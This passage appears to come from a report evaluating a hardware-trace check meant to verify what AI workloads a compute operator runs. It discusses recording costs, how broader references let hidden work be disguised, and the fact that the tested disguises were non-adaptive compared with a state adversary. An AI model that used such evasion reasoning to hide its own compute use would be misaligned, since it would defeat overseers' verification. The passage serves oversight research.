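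It is also unknown how well the check works when an operator declares many kinds of work. Recording an operator's 50 models in both phases of inference, for 15 minutes in each of four sessions, would take about 100 hours of chip time, which is feasible. But commercial servers run at many different loads, and each load may need its own recordings. As the reference covers more kinds of work, the check has to accept a wider range of traces, so hidden work is easier to disguise.

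The disguises in the test were fixed in advance and did not adapt to the detector. They also didn't include the kind that had most reduced detection in earlier studies. Scher and Thiergart had in mind a well-resourced state that can run any code it likes, a much harder opponent than the ones Kimpson tested.
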